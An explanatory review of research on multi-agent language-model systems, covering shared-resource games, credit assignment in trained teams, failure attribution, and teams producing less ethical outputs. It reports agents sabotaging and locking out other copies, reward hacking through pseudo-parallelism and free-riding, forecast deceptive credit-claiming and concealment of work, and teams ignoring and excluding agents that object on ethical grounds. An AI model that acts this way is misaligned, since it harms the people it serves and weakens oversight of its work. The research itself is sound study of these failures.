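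In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the fishing task. Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a round, and an agent that can't cover this from its catch and savings starves and drops out permanently. Even when the lake was healthy and could supply 50 tons, more than the 35 the group needed, only 52.5% of groups finished without anyone starving. Several of the models are small, so the strongest systems of 2026 might do better.

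Doing well on reasoning tests is not enough to sustain the resource either. *Cooperate or Collapse* found that models with higher scores on these tests also sustained the resource for longer. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) compared eleven models, including GPT-5 and o3, in a similar game and found no such consistent link. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini had nearly perfect scores on several of the tests, but their groups still used up the resource early.

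Rehm also let agents write their own laws as short programs, which the simulation enforced once a majority voted for them. With the healthy lake, this raised survival without starvation from 52.5% to 75%. The gain is promising but could be due to chance, since its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correction for the study's six comparisons.

When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, laws raised survival only from 0% to 2.5%. A group could have saved itself by removing one member early. Agents often proposed removals but voted nearly all of them down, and most of the proposals would have removed two or more members at once.

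Starting with a treasury of 100 tons raised survival to 27.5%. The shortfall in a well-managed lake was at most 7 tons a round, so this reserve could have fed everyone for the whole game. But the agents still had to pass a law to distribute the reserve, and they also had to avoid overfishing the lake. Most groups did not manage both.

### Groups that can reward and punish

In the public goods game, a planner could use a subsidy to make contributing worthwhile. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would create such incentives for one another. Their simulation, SanctSim, gives seven agents 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. Contributions to the group's common pot grow by 60%, and the members share the result equally. In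 the group that allows sanctions, an agent can spend a token to give another agent one token or to take away three.

| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
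| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

Models that contributed more also tended to choose the group with sanctions, but this does not show that sanctions made them contribute more. Models already inclined to cooperate may have chosen that group because they could reward others there. Assigning agents to groups with and without sanctions, instead of letting them choose, would be a better test.

The payoffs also show why contributions are a poor measure of success. If nobody contributes or punishes, each agent gets 40 tokens a round, and each token contributed adds 0.6 to the total. A reward moves a token between agents, while a punishment destroys four. At its rate of contribution, the o3-mini group should have earned about 47.5 tokens per agent per round without punishment. It earned 37, so punishment must have destroyed more than 10 tokens per agent per round, leaving the group worse off than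 if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o, which never punished, earned more than Llama while contributing less.

People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models cooperate less, since o1-mini often calculated that keeping its tokens would give it the highest payoff. This may be more true of the models they tested than of reasoning in general. In Rehm's shrinking-lake experiment, letting the same models reason at length raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%, because they proposed and passed more of the necessary removals.

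### Why similar agents fail together

Agents sharing a lake can do well if they all show the same restraint, but many other resources are shared well only when agents do different things, or the same thing at different times. Copies of one model can be bad at this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

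The behaviour makes sense for each agent individually. If a free slot goes to whichever request arrives next, an agent that sends requests twice as often gets nearly twice as many slots, as long as the others don't react. If all the agents double their requests, no agent's share changes and the system has twice as many requests to reject.

People in the same position might also flood the queue, but probably not all at once. Some would wait, try at night or ask the others to take turns. Anthropic found much less variety among its agents. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a third, where each agent was free to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program and ran into similar failures.

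Correlated mistakes can make a system much more likely to fail. Suppose each of 20 agents has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake, and the system fails if more than half of them make it. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of failure is less than one in a million. If all 20 agents always make the same choice, the chance is 10%. The average number of mistakes is two in both cases, so testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the difference.

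Similarity among agents also complicates credit assignment. When more agents flood a queue than are needed to jam it, removing any one of them leaves it jammed, so each has a marginal contribution of zero, like the surplus contributors to the threshold prize. The useful counterfactual changes the behavior of all the agents together, for example by limiting how often each may send a request.

The learning agents in the bar problem could settle on different nights because they chose partly at random and each learned from its own results. Copies of a language model with identical prompts have less to set them apart.

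Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules. It also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. A forum may not be enough by itself, because the agents that built the same two kinds of program could already talk to one another.

Agents with different information can still form the same opinion. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and together these favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. The agents tended to settle on what they already had in common instead of emphasising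 the facts that only they knew.

### Incentives that work all at once or not at all

If similar agents make the same choice, they should also respond to an incentive together. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this with 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8. The agents choose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. One reward peaks at position 12, where it is worth 12g. A planner would like the agents to resist this reward and offers a bonus γ at position 0. Agents also earn a little for being where their neighbours are.

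Qian published the predictions and the rules for judging them before running the experiment. The theory under test predicted that the group's average distance from position 0 would change smoothly with g and γ. It assumed that agents would stay spread out, but they clustered in all 72 runs, so the formal verdict was that the test was inconclusive.

Whenever the bonus exceeded the peak reward, all 20 agents went to position 0 in every run. When the bonus was smaller, they nearly always gathered at or near position 12. Under identical conditions, with a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven groups settled near the peak and one settled near position 0.

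In a follow-up comparison from the same starting point, raising γ by 0.5 had no useful effect, while lowering g by 0.5 moved all eight groups to position 0. Qian labels this comparison exploratory. It is also uneven, because raising γ increased the bonus by 8%, while lowering g cut the competing reward by 71%, from 8.4 to 2.4.

One would also expect a sudden switch from identical agents reading the same table of payoffs. If every agent needs a bonus of 8.4 to switch, raising the bonus from 6 to 7 has no effect, but if their thresholds are spread evenly between 4 and 12, the same increase makes an eighth of them switch. The result is therefore a good warning about populations built from one model, but it doesn't show that mixed populations would switch as suddenly. A planner facing a uniform group could make many small increases without effect and wrongly conclude that incentives don't work.

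### Does strict governance cost welfare for nothing?

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that strict governance with taxes, random audits and temporary bans cut welfare in their simulation by 40.2%, from 181.4 to 108.5, without reducing harm. They measured harm as toxicity, the average estimated probability that an accepted interaction is harmful, which was 0.300 in both cases.

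The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of governance. Both groups had three honest agents, but the group without governance had two less honest ones, while the strictly governed group had four others, including an openly adversarial one. The gains and losses from each interaction also differed. Since the governed group had a worse mix of agents, equal toxicity could even mean that the rules helped.

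Tests that changed one rule at a time within the strict scenario give a clearer picture:

| Change to the strict rules | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| No transaction tax | 0.294 | 136.2 |
| No audits | 0.299 | 111.9 |
| Bans only at a much higher level of harm | 0.327 | 147.0 |
| Bans at a lower level of harm | 0.335 | 38.2 |

The tax caused losses and brought no benefit, and the audits made almost no difference. The bans reduced toxicity by about 8% compared with the lenient setting, but they also reduced welfare by 26%. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is. Toxicity is also an average, so a rule that halves the number of interactions can halve the total harm while leaving average toxicity unchanged.

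The tax could hardly have worked, because the agents in these tests follow fixed scripts and are not language models. They pay the tax and behave as before. The fixed scripts also explain the paper's most dramatic result, in which charging agents for the harm they cause others lowered welfare from 262 to −67. Toxicity stayed exactly the same because no agent changed its behaviour. Welfare fell because the charge counted existing harm that the figure of 262 had left out.

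The figure of −67 in turn overstates the damage, because the whole harm is counted against each of the two parties to an interaction, and so is counted twice. When each party bore half, welfare was 97. In a companion simulation where the standard for accepting an interaction could adapt, toxicity fell by 34% and welfare more than doubled.

### Cooperation through manipulation

A planner that counts only cooperative acts has no reason to avoid deceiving or frightening agents into them. de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, propose a score that counts such methods against the result:

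Ethical Cooperation Score = C × A × I × F.

C is the cooperation rate, A is autonomy, I is the integrity of the information agents receive, and F is how evenly the influence falls on well-connected and peripheral agents. All four range from 0 to 1. Because the score is a product rather than an average, high cooperation can't make up for a complete loss of autonomy.

They tested the score on a simulated network of 80 agents. A language model wrote campaigns to promote cooperation, and a selection rule picked which to use. One rule chose whatever would raise cooperation most. Another banned fear, misleading claims and very intense campaigns, then weighed the expected cooperation against the pressure on agents:

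| Selection rule | C | A | I | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cooperation | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.959 | 0.888 | 0.645 |
| Bans and limits on pressure | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.741 |

The reversal in the ranking follows largely from how the model is set up. The 80 agents are equations, in which exposure to a campaign raises the chance of cooperating and, by a separate formula, lowers autonomy:

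A = 1 − 0.18 × (average of exposure × susceptibility).

The 0.18 is an assumption. Without A, the scores would be nearly tied, at 0.743 and 0.752. The language model consistently proposed moral appeals with factual claims, and the researchers added the manipulative, fear-based alternatives to test the selection rules.

A comparison with no campaign would have been useful. Cooperation started at about 0.65, so a group that stayed at that level without a campaign, and lost no autonomy, integrity or fairness, would score about 0.65. The campaign that produced the most cooperation scored no higher than that.

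Rehm's voting experiments offer better evidence on manipulation, because actual language models cast the votes. When a lake could not feed everyone, agents facing a law that would remove them accepted it 34% of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

The design of the ballot also affected the votes. Rehm varied only when a law would remove a member. If the removal was immediate, the preview named the member and 8% of votes were in favour. If it came in a later round, the preview named no one and 55% were in favour. Most voters noticed that the deferred version removed someone, since two-thirds mentioned the removal when explaining their vote. Telling them who would eventually be removed reduced support to 33%.

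These interventions differ in ways that a cooperation rate does not measure. The universalization sentence gives agents a useful fact, the sentence about duty changes their goal, and the deferred ballot withholds information about who will bear the burden. A usable score would have to distinguish these effects in real agents, whose autonomy nobody can calculate from a formula. One possible test is whether an agent would make the same choice with full information, and Rehm's ballots show how to run it.

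### What a simulation can show about deployed agents

Prompts can also override the payoffs that a simulation is meant to test. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four small open models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, pollution was the equilibrium. When the prompt described each role's motives, the groups almost never reached it, even when they were shown the full payoff table. Without the descriptions, the larger Qwen model reached it in 90% of runs and the smaller one in 65%, while the Llama and Mistral models still never did.

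The other 41 scenarios suggest that removing the persona does not lead the Qwen models to follow the payoffs, as this result might imply. In those scenarios the clean outcome was the equilibrium. Without a persona, the larger Qwen model reached it in only 17% of runs when the payoffs were visible, compared with 96% when they were not. An agent that followed the payoffs would have done well in both kinds of scenario. The prompt without personas told agents to act strategically, and the model may have taken this as a cue to choose the selfish-sounding option.

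Changing only the story of a game can also change the result. Curvo and colleagues wrote a mathematically equivalent version of the fishing game in which housemates had to remove rubbish instead of sharing fish. GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in a month, sustained the house for the full year. Llama-2-13B did too, although it had failed at fishing even with the universalization sentence. A survival rate of 53% in a fishing game is therefore not an estimate of how often agents would preserve a shared computing budget.

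Simulations are more useful for finding failures and comparing designs. One jammed queue is enough to show that an operator should limit requests, however rare such jams are. Rehm's ballots are good evidence of how wording affects those eight models, because only the wording changed. Qian's whole project cost under $139, so a company could afford to test its own agents, with its actual prompts and several variations, before letting the agents share anything valuable.

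Agents based on different models can behave differently in the same situation, so a team that tests how its agents share a resource would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed models. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without mentioning the other copies. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 sabotaged one another, and most of their runs ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the others.

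## Dividing credit and blame within teams of language models

An owner who runs several language models as a team can train the models together as well as write their prompts. Training them together requires deciding how much each model contributed to the team's result. When the team fails, the owner needs to know which model to fix.

### How a shared reward lets a model coast

The simplest team has two members. A Thinker writes out reasoning about a maths problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. A program checks the answer and gives both models the same reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

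Suppose the Solver gets 60% of the problems right without help. A Thinker that writes nothing then receives an average reward of 0.6. An unskilled Thinker that tries to help may receive less, because misleading messages could lower the Solver's accuracy to 55%. Training will then push the Thinker towards blank messages, even if it could have learned to raise the Solver's accuracy to 70%.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) studied ReMA, a training framework in which one model plans the reasoning and another carries it out. After training, the second model often wrote blanks at intermediate steps, which left the work to the planner and led to wrong answers. Its steps also affected the later reasoning much less than the planner's did. Instructions against trivial responses reduced the problem but did not remove it.

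### Rescoring the answer without one member

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply the difference reward to such teams. In their method, CCPO, agent i's credit is

Δᵢ = R_joint − R₋ᵢ,

where R_joint is the team's score and R₋ᵢ is the score without agent i's contribution. To remove the Thinker, they have the Solver answer the same problem with no message. They train mainly with GRPO, an algorithm that has the team attempt each problem several times and judges each attempt against the average for that problem. Four attempts might go like this:

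| Attempt | Team's answer | Solver's answer alone | Shared reward | Thinker's credit under CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | right | wrong | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | wrong | right | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |

The shared reward treats attempts 1 and 2 alike, whereas CCPO rewards the Thinker only for attempt 2, where the Solver's solo answer was wrong. But each row's pairing of a solo answer with a Thinker message is arbitrary, because the solo answers are separate attempts. If the Solver gets half of its solo answers right, the messages in attempts 1 and 2 would each receive 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, and those in attempts 3 and 4 would each receive −0.5. GRPO already gives these values with a shared reward, because it subtracts the average reward of 0.5.

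Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, for the same reason that clamping does in the bar problem. They also give a condition under which it reduces noise relative to a raw shared reward. Compared with subtracting GRPO's average, subtracting the score of a single solo answer seems more likely to add noise.

CCPO's other change may matter more. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver instead gets

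g·z_joint + (1 − g)·z_solo,

where z_joint and z_solo are the team's score and the Solver's solo score on a common scale. The weight g rises with the Thinker's average contribution in recent training. It rises slowly, though. If the Thinker lifts accuracy from 60% to 65%, g is only about 0.52, so almost half of the Solver's reward depends on its solo answers. CCPO may therefore improve a team partly by training a better Solver.

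The table shows accuracy on two of the five maths benchmarks:

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

Across all five benchmarks, CCPO beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. This is fairly weak evidence, because each figure comes from a single training run and AMC23 has only 40 questions, so a difference of 10 points is four answers. CCPO also used more computation. With a different optimizer, GSPO, CCPO won four comparisons, lost three and tied three.

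Li and colleagues also removed the trained Thinkers at test time. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Thinkers were contributing something. The same test on teams trained with a shared reward would show whether CCPO had made the Thinkers contribute more.

### Credit along a chain of models

Many teams are longer chains, in which each model builds on the work of those before it. *COSAC* gives the k-th agent in a chain the credit

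Aₖ = E[R | a₁, …, aₖ] − E[R | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁],

which is the team reward one would expect just after the agent acts, minus the reward one would have expected just before. Suppose a coding team passes 50% of its tests on average. With this particular plan it would pass 70%, with this plan and this code 40%, and after this review 90%. The planner's credit is +20, the coder's −30 and the reviewer's +50. The three add up to 40, the team's improvement on its usual result, whereas marginal contributions often fail to add up.

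An agent's credit includes its effect on the agents that act after it. Suppose plan A is worth 0.10 more than plan B on its own, and also raises the coder's chance of picking the better of two designs from 50% to 80%. If the better design is worth 0.40 more than the other, this indirect effect adds 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12, so plan A is worth 0.22 more in total.

COSAC estimates these quantities by fitting a regression that predicts the team's reward from what each agent did. The later agents then generate several alternative continuations, and the regression scores them, so the tests don't need to be rerun. CCPO's shortcut is harder to extend to such chains because it relies on an agent that can finish the task alone.

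The basic regression adds up a separate effect for each agent, so it has the same weakness as VDN. In one test game, two agents each picked a number and won only if both numbers were odd or both were even. Agents trained with basic COSAC lost more reward during training than agents trained with a shared reward. Adding terms for pairs of actions to the regression reversed this result.

Accurate credit improved learning less than one might expect. In simulated chains of 16 agents, where the true credit is known, COSAC's estimates had one-thirtieth the error of a shared reward. But in chains of ten, its regret (the reward lost during training compared with the best possible) was only 18% lower than with a shared reward. With four agents, the two methods were about equal, and with two agents, the shared reward did slightly better. A shared reward is noisy, but averaging over many attempts removes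 much of the noise.

The tests with language models were small. Four copies of a small Qwen model answered science questions in turn, and COSAC's regret was 17% lower than the shared reward's when the team had to agree on the right answer. When the reward counted individual right answers, the difference was about 7%. In a coding team with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer, COSAC's regret was 61% lower, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain. COSAC did better on four tasks and worse on four, and the two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs. COSAC may help a team learn faster, but there is little evidence yet that it improves the team's final performance.

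### Claiming credit instead of earning it

Li and colleagues also propose a cheaper method, SEPO, in which the models judge one another. Each model rates its own contribution and its partner's. A weighted average of a model's own rating and the one from its partner gives its score, and dividing by the sum of both scores gives its share of the credit. The model's reward is then

rᵢ = 1 + 0.2bᵢ if the answer is right, and rᵢ = −1 − 0.2bᵢ if it is wrong,

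where bᵢ is the model's share minus its average share over the attempts at that problem. Suppose the Thinker rates itself 0.8 and the Solver rates it 0.4. With equal weights its score is 0.6. If the Solver's score is 0.4, the Thinker's share is 60%, and if its usual share is 50%, bᵢ is 0.1. It then gets 1.02 for a right answer and −1.02 for a wrong one. A model can therefore gain by rating itself highly when the answer is probably right and modestly when it is probably wrong.

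The factor of 0.2 is meant to keep such gains small. A right answer earns at least 0.8, and a wrong one at most −0.8. But optimizers such as GRPO also divide rewards by how much they vary between attempts. If every attempt at a problem is right, the rewards differ only because of the ratings. With two such attempts, rewards of 1.02 and 0.98 would become +1 and −1, as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. On easy problems, where most attempts succeed, the ratings could therefore have far more influence than one would expect from the factor of 0.2.

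SEPO beat the shared reward in four of ten comparisons with GSPO, lost two and tied four. Li and colleagues warn that the ratings can be noisy or exploitable, and leave unreliable or adversarial partners to future work.

The problem could affect any training that rewards agents for their apparent contribution. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August, Anderson (2026) warns that such training gives agents a reason to free-ride, claim credit deceptively and disguise their work so that others cannot take credit for it. In automated research, for example, where agents can all see each other's code changes, they might learn to make their own hard to follow.

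There is little direct evidence for this forecast yet, and the closest evidence concerns other kinds of bonus. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists "pseudo-parallelism" as a known failure, where a coordinating model starts sub-agents that do no useful work because it earns a bonus for running agents in parallel.

Models do not seem to claim undue credit by default. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs divided the credit for a harvest and the blame for a capture. Among people, the partner at the safer location claimed 47% of the credit but accepted only 30% of the blame. Language-model agents in that position took 43% of each. But the experiment did not train the agents on their claims, so it cannot show what they would learn if credit were rewarded.

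*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) has a language model score each agent's contribution and hides the scores from the agents to prevent gaming. Hiding them can work when the scores only decide how much weight each agent's answer gets. It would not be enough if the scores also served as training rewards, because training would reinforce whatever raised them, even if the agents never saw them.

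False claims are less likely to earn a Thinker credit under CCPO, which scores the answer and ignores what the Thinker says about its own role. CCPO could still encourage agents to hide useful knowledge. If a Thinker teaches its partner a method that the partner can reuse alone, the partner's solo score rises and the Thinker's future credit falls. An agent that could anticipate this would earn more credit by keeping its partner dependent on it.

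### Finding the step that caused a failure

Errors in credit partly cancel out over thousands of training attempts. A developer who wants to know why a team failed on one particular task cannot rely on this. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turn this problem into a test. They write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. If agent i makes a mistake at step t, let τ^(i,t) be the same run with a correct action in its place. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

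Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single task, and each contributed one failure. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

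Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps. It identified the most agents (53.5%) when it read the whole log at once, and the most steps (only 14.2%) when it went through the log step by step. Random guessing would have found about 21% of agents and 12% of steps. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on steps was close to zero.

The individual verdicts were unreliable but more useful in aggregate. Every method named Magentic-One's web-browsing agent most often, as did the experts. A developer could therefore learn which agent to improve first without knowing exactly what went wrong in each run.

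Later methods have done much better on the same dataset. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which starts where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the information that each step used. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have prevented the failure. The table compares EMFA with earlier approaches, including CHIEF, another 2026 method, which arranges the log into a causal graph. None of the methods had access to the task's correct answer.

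| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The improvement since 2025 is large, although EMFA identifies the faulty step in only two more of the 58 Magentic-One logs than CHIEF does. EMFA applies fixed rules about responsibility, such as how to divide it between an agent that wrote a plan and one that carried it out. Some of its gain may come from matching the annotators' conventions, and the rules might not suit another team. Liao and colleagues got better results with GPT-4o than with three newer open models, so a stronger model is not necessarily better at assigning blame.

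*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement of up to 8.27% in step accuracy over earlier methods on Who&When. The result is not directly comparable with EMFA's because DCFA uses the correct final answer during diagnosis. That answer is available when a developer tests a system on known problems, but often not when someone investigates a failure in live use.

### What a fuller record adds

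The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not the prompts and messages it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When cases impossible to attribute reliably. For example, an agent that searches for the wrong year may have misread its instructions or followed bad ones, and its output looks the same either way.

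Chen and colleagues built a separate benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failures from three systems. It records the agents' inputs, tool use and configuration, and lets an investigator rerun the system. With the full record and the right answer to the task, an investigating agent identified 65.9% of the responsible agents and 30.3% of the steps. Without the inputs and configuration, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Rerunning parts of the failed run to test hypotheses raised accuracy on steps to 33.3% but made almost no difference for agents. Keeping complete records therefore seems a more valuable starting point for developers than rerunning failures.

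These figures do not continue the trend on Who&When, because TraceElephant has different failures and a different rule for assigning blame. Suppose a search agent invents a date and a fact-checking agent, the verifier, approves it. Correcting either step would save the run. Who&When blames the search agent because its error came first, whereas TraceElephant blames the verifier because the team could still have recovered until the verifier approved the date.

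The Who&When rule marks where the error began, while the TraceElephant rule marks where the safeguard failed. A developer could reasonably want to fix both, but a tool trained to match one set of labels would be penalized for identifying the other point. Even with a shared rule, experts' first labels in TraceElephant agreed only moderately on steps (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat better on agents (0.72).

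### When no single agent is at fault

Both benchmarks require a single culprit, although Zhang and colleagues note that several agents often make mistakes in the same run. Suppose two agents each put a wrong figure into a report, and the report fails if either figure is wrong. Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that the later steps are also correct once an error is fixed, so the first error is decisive. Liao and colleagues let the run continue from the corrected step, and if the second agent repeats its mistake, neither error is decisive. Wang and colleagues choose the correction that would reduce the failure most, and here the two corrections could tie.

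A team can also produce a bad outcome even when no step looks like an obvious mistake. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single models with teams of the same model on the same 12 tasks. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal, such as a plan to raise a bank's lending profits. Each of these ten was based on conduct that had led to a US federal enforcement action. The team's agents acted as managers, specialists and interns and communicated by email, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The single model was given the list of roles and simulated the discussion before writing, so it could draw on the same range of viewpoints.

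The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work and the coders approved one another's changes. One task was a news recommender that had to maximise views, and the other was a policy for choosing which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

For the proposals, a language model scored business value against a rubric from consulting competitions, and ethics against the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the software, Shen and colleagues ran the programs and measured views against misinformation, and cost against missed sepsis cases. They put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average score of teams minus that of single models:

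| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis policy | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

In the bank task, for example, a single Opus 4.1 declined to target the bank's most profitable customers, who were often poorer households and minorities, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed using low-income postcodes to find customers, offering them repeated refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. In a blog post on the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single model scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

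The difference in ethics is unlikely to be an artefact of the scoring. Single models refused more often, but refusals explain only about 22% of the gap on the proposals. Human raters who scored 74 proposals without knowing where they came from found the same gap, giving teams an average of 0.38 and single models 0.72, though their scores correlated only moderately (0.57) with the language model's.

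The finding that teams were more effective needs more caution. Shen and colleagues designed the tasks so that business goals conflict with ethics. In the news task, for example, misinformation attracts more views, so recommending more of it raises the business score and lowers the ethics score. A model that refuses to write a harmful plan also gets a low business score. Much of the teams' advantage may therefore come from greater willingness to write such plans rather than greater skill. Comparing business scores with refusals excluded would help separate the two.

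Shen and colleagues suggest two main causes based on the transcripts: each agent sees only a small part of the task once a manager splits it up, and constraints the manager leaves out of the instructions tend to disappear. An agent asked for financial projections produced them without considering who would pay the fees. In the news task, single models usually combined a language model with fixed safeguards against unreliable articles, while teams mostly left the safeguards out.

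The other cause is that objections did not affect the final product. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns, then left those agents out of later messages. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced program itself. These are plausible explanations, but transcripts alone cannot establish how much each contributed. An experiment could give every agent the full brief and measure how much of the gap remained.

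The choice of model mattered more than how the agents were connected, which made little difference across 90 versions of the consultancy. With Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, the gap between the team and the single model nearly disappeared on the proposals and the sepsis policy but stayed the same on the news task. With GPT-4.1, the gap was small because the single model's ethics scores were low too. Better training of individual models can therefore help a team, but developers cannot assume it will.

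Searching for the decisive error would be of limited use in the bank case. If one specialist had refused to help, the others could have worked around it, just as they stopped emailing agents that objected. Each specialist's marginal contribution to the harm could then be zero, like that of a surplus contributor to the threshold prize. The agent that wrote the final proposal could have prevented the harm, but it could also have prevented almost any other bad proposal, so blaming it would reflect its position more than it would explain what went wrong. Shen and colleagues' counterfactual replaces the whole team with one model, which locates the problem in how the team divided its work. They suggest designing task divisions and lines of communication so that a constraint reaches every agent it concerns. Simply adding reviewers did not close the gap.

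## Pricing agents whose cooperation harms buyers

The team that planned to profit from the bank's customers could work well together and still do harm, because the customers were not part of the team. The same problem can occur in markets when sellers cooperate by not undercutting one another, which leaves buyers paying higher prices.

Suppose buyers want 100 − p units of a product at price p, and each unit costs 10 to make. The buyers' gain is what the units are worth to them minus what they pay.

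| Price | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |
| 17 | 83 | 581 | 3,444.5 | 4,025.5 |
| 55 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |

A monopolist would charge 55, which leaves buyers 3,037.5 worse off than a price of 10 would. Sellers receive 2,025 of that, and the other 1,012.5 is lost because buyers give up 45 units that they valued at more than the cost of making them.

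Even a total that includes the buyers can understate the harm to them. At a price of 17, buyers lose 15% of their gain while the total falls by only 0.6%, because nearly all of what they lose goes to the sellers.

The sellers face a social dilemma. Two sellers that share the market at a price of 55 earn 1,012.5 each. If one cuts its price to 54, it wins every buyer and earns 44 × 46 = 2,024, so the high price is not an equilibrium in a single round. In a repeated game, the other seller can retaliate. If it sold at cost for one round, the seller that cut its price would lose 1,012.5 in profit, slightly more than the 1,011.5 it gained. Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by this kind of reward and punishment.

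### Can sellers learn to collude quickly enough to matter?

In 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple learning programs could collude without communicating. Two Q-learning sellers each chose among 15 prices, based on what both had charged in the previous period. They learned to charge high prices and to punish price cuts before gradually returning to the earlier level.

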